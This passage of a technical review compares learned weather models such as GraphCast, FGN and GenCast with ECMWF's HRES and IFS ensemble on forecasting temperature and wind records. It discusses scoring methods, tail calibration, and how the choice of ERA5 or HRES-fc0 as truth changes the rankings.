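- **The grid.** When HRES-fc0 determined the records, it contained 338,235 wind records, over six times as many as ERA5. The thresholds still came from ERA5's 31 km grid, so many of these "records" probably reflect the stronger winds of a finer grid and not unprecedented weather. HRES has that finer grid, and Pangu-Weather learned from ERA5.
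- **A warm tendency.** HRES forecast slightly too many heat records at short lead times, which a score on record days rewards.

A limit on extrapolation may still contribute, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 was trained on data up to 2019, so some of the "records" in its test were within the range of its local training data. The version that starts from ECMWF's analysis was fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 from 2016 to 2021, which includes both test years. It underestimated records that were in its training data, which a failure to extrapolate cannot explain.

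### What a single forecast reveals about records

Biegert and colleagues applied the threshold weighting to the potential CRPS, which measures how informative a forecast is after the best possible statistical correction. For monthly records, they subtracted the record for each place and month from both the forecast and the observed value, fitted the correction to these differences, and scored only the part above zero.

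In the 2020 test, GraphCast did better than HRES for every variable (temperature, wind, sea-level pressure and daily rainfall), kind of record and lead time. FuXi was usually close behind. This is consistent with the finding that GraphCast's raw values are too low on record days. If temperatures have often reached 40 °C when GraphCast forecast 36 °C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning even though the model's map never shows a record.

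Biegert and colleagues tested how much the scores improve when the same 702 forecasts per grid point are used both to fit the correction and to score it. They fitted the correction for Pangu-Weather and HRES to data from 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking mostly held for the hottest and coldest 1% of values, but the one-day-ahead scores for extreme pressure were about six times as high as when the same forecasts were used for both steps.

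The separate test years cannot show which model forecasts records better. The fitted distributions contain only values from 2018 and 2019, and those years belong to the archive that defines the records, so both models give any new record a probability of zero and get the same score. GraphCast leads on records only in potential performance, and a forecaster could not achieve that lead with this correction.

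The comparison also uses a 1.5° grid, on which each cell covers as much area as 36 cells of the 0.25° grid. Averaging over such areas removes local peaks, where HRES's detail is most useful, particularly for wind. In 93.5% of the combinations of grid point, variable and lead time, no model was significantly better than all the others for values above the 99th percentile.

The two sides have since worked together. Biegert and colleagues, including Zhang, describe a follow-up that compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Aurora on the heat, cold and wind records of 2022. All four models started from the same analysis, which also served as the truth. HRES was ahead when scored on record days alone. It was best only at short lead times under the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, and worst at long ones under a squared error that also counts false alarms. The learned models forecast records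 less often, and their errors were mostly misses, while those of HRES were mostly false alarms. The ranking changed mainly because of these calibration errors, and much less because of differences in how well the models distinguish record days from others.

### Ensembles and the heat records of 2022

An ensemble can assign a 10% probability to a record even when its mean is far from record-breaking, so comparing ensembles avoids the mismatch between a mean and a single run. Wessel and colleagues compared FGN and the operational version of GenCast with IFS ENS on 2 m temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested a version of IFS ENS with a statistical correction fitted to 2018 and 2019. All the systems started from ECMWF's operational analyses, and the forecasts were evaluated against HRES-fc0. A record was a value above ERA5's maximum for 1979–2017 at that place,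 month and hour.

They also tested tail calibration, which asks whether a forecast's probabilities for extremes are correct. It has two conditions. Events above the threshold t must happen as often as the forecasts say on average. Once one happens, its size must also fit the forecast. For the size, the test computes

( F(y) − F(t) ) / ( 1 − F(t) )

for every observed value y above t. Suppose a forecast gave a 10% chance of exceeding 38 °C and a 5% chance of exceeding 40 °C. If the temperature reaches 40 °C, the result is (0.95 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0.5, the middle of the forecast's range for such an event. Over many events the results should spread evenly between 0 and 1. A cluster near 1 would mean that extremes, when they come, are worse than forecast.

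| Record heat over land, 2022 | IFS ENS | IFS ENS, corrected | GenCast, operational | FGN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score at 72 hours, improvement on IFS ENS | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records observed for each one forecast, 72 hours | 1.48 | 0.72 | About 0.95 | About 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every member, 12 to 120 hours | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

FGN's advantage over IFS ENS at 72 hours was as large for records as for the hottest 10% of values. FGN and GenCast both improved on IFS ENS by about 30% at 12 hours, but by only 14 to 18% at 120 hours. Their forecasts also closely matched the sizes of the extremes. Their advantage was largest over Asia, while in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes GenCast was almost level with IFS ENS on records.

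The last row of the table could mislead, because it covers only days when a record was broken. The corrected IFS ENS missed as few records as FGN, but it forecast about 40% more records than occurred. FGN also benefits from having 64 ensemble members, compared with 50 for IFS ENS.

London broke its temperature record on 19 July 2022, during the British heatwave. In forecasts made 36 and 12 hours earlier, every IFS ensemble member was too cool, while the learned ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. For Brussels, the learned ensembles at first forecast too much heat, then corrected this as the day approached.

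Wessel and colleagues also found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the IFS ensemble mean in more than 80% of record-breaking cases. They interpret this as evidence that a single run doesn't shrink towards the mean. But a randomly chosen ensemble member would be above the mean only about half the time, even on record days. HRES must therefore either be generally warmer than the ensemble or contain more information about the outcome. HRES's finer grid could produce both effects, since the ensemble's grid was coarser in 2022 than it is now.

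### Deeper records, cold and wind

FGN was trained on data up to 2021, so a 2022 value above the 1979–2017 maximum did not always exceed the values in its training data. *Beyond the record* avoids this problem by taking records from 1979–2021. It also measures how far each event exceeded the old record, in units of the year-to-year variation of the local monthly extreme. If the June maximum at some place typically varies by 2 °C from year to year and the record is 36 °C, a June day above 38 °C exceeds the record by more than one unit.

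The study compares IFS ENS with FGN, ArchesWeatherGen, a small version of GenCast and U-Cast (a convolutional network) at 1.5° and lead times of 2 to 10 days. Scored against ERA5, the learned ensembles beat IFS ENS on heat and cold records at almost every depth and lead time. For heat, their advantage grew with depth, partly because IFS ENS forecast too many of the deepest records. Most of this advantage remained when the forecasts were scored against HRES-fc0. For wind, the gains shrank for deeper records and longer lead times. Some of the better scores came mainly from fewer false alarms on days when no record fell.

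These results weaken the claim that learned models cannot forecast beyond local experience. In June, Zhang and his co-author Sebastian Engelke still suspected that ensembles would face similar limits to single-forecast models (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*). The limits they proposed would apply equally to GraphCast and an ensemble trained on ERA5, yet the ensembles did not lose skill on heat records as the record-breaking margins grew. However, a local record is a weaker test than the cyclone experiment because the training data may contain similar heat in other places.

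### Two analyses, two sets of records

The choice of dataset used as truth affects results for extremes more than for averages. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, using the same thresholds. Only 317,268 cases were records in both, so about half of ERA5's records were missing from HRES-fc0, though many of the unmatched cases were close to each other in place and time. HRES-fc0 has many more records than ERA5 in mountains and along coasts, and it is cooler than ERA5 over much of the tropics and South and East Asia.

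A learned model reproduces characteristics of the dataset it trained on, so its ranking depends on which dataset is used as truth. When ERA5 replaced HRES-fc0 as the truth, IFS ENS beat FGN and operational GenCast on the Brier score for records 72 hours ahead, at midnight UTC, but the learned ensembles were still ahead at 84 hours, around noon UTC. Their scores worsened mostly because they gave high probabilities to records that existed only in HRES-fc0, which counted as hits against HRES-fc0 and false alarms against ERA5. The older GenCast, which was trained on and initialized from ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat IFS ENS when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all the systems when scored against HRES-fc0.

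*Beyond the record* reports that changing only the reference data could also reverse the rankings of single forecasts for 2020, the main test year of Zhang and colleagues.

Wessel and colleagues also checked the forecasts against measurements at 5,778 weather stations, defining records from each station's own history. FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of IFS ENS at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. For both learned ensembles, 50 to 52% of the station records were above every member, compared with 62 to 63% for IFS ENS. The learned ensembles' advantage is smaller than the 24% measured against HRES-fc0, and every system missed far more records than in the gridded comparison. Part of this is due to the usual difference between a grid cell and a station, because none of the systems was corrected for individual stations.

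### Getting the probability of a record right

FGN's near-perfect calibration also depends on the data used as truth. *Post-processing probabilities of exceeding historical heat records* (Wang, Zhang and Hou, 2026) tested the same model on 2022 records of daily maximum temperature, using ERA5 as truth on a 1.5° grid. In the first seven days of the forecasts, FGN predicted 0.37 records for each one that occurred, while IFS ENS predicted 1.09. FGN's Brier score was still about 11% lower (better) than that of IFS ENS, because FGN was better at identifying which days would bring a record.

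A warning service that used these raw probabilities would expect far too few records, so it would want to correct them. The common correction, which fits a bell curve to past forecasts and outcomes, lowered FGN's average CRPS from 0.96 to 0.69 °C, but FGN then forecast 1.97 records for each one observed. The corrected IFS ENS forecast 2.8 for each one observed, and its Brier score for records worsened although its CRPS improved. One standard deviation beyond the record, the corrected FGN forecast 6.7 times too many events, though only 654 cases were that extreme. Wessel and colleagues found the same overforecasting in their corrected IFS ENS and attribute it to the bell curve's upper tail, which is too heavy for record temperatures.

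Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to turn Pangu-Weather's single forecasts into an ensemble, with a loss that puts extra weight on extremes. On the same records, it forecast 1.07 records for each one observed and had a lower Brier score than the corrected FGN. It was trained on forecasts from 2018 to 2020, so unlike the potential CRPS, this result did not involve fitting to the observations used for testing. It suggests that much of the missing information about records can be recovered from a single-forecast model, though the network also received data on the land surface and recent weather. At lead times of 8 to 10 days, the corrected FGN was clearly better at ranking days by their risk of a record.

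### Where the evidence runs out

The largest gap in the evidence on records is rain. Zhang and colleagues left it out because ERA5's rainfall is too unreliable. Biegert and colleagues included it and found GraphCast ahead, but they judged the forecasts against ERA5's rainfall, so the result is weak evidence about records at rain gauges. None of the ensemble comparisons on records covers rain.

The ensemble evidence comes almost entirely from 2022, and a few large heatwaves dominate the data for any single year. The IFS ensemble has since moved to a finer grid, and nobody has repeated the comparison using the current system, AIFS ENS or WeatherNext 3. Only one ensemble test covers wind, and it used a coarse grid that averages out the strongest local gusts.

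Case studies of individual events also reveal forecast errors that scores at single points miss. Messori and colleagues describe the cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, when the temperature at one place fell by 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, learned models predicted the front's timing and position better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the learned models did not reproduce its extreme temperature gradient. High-resolution physical models produced a sharp front, though weaker than the real one. For the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather matched HRES locally but had larger errors over the whole region and period. HRES did worse on the sharp cooling that followed the peak.
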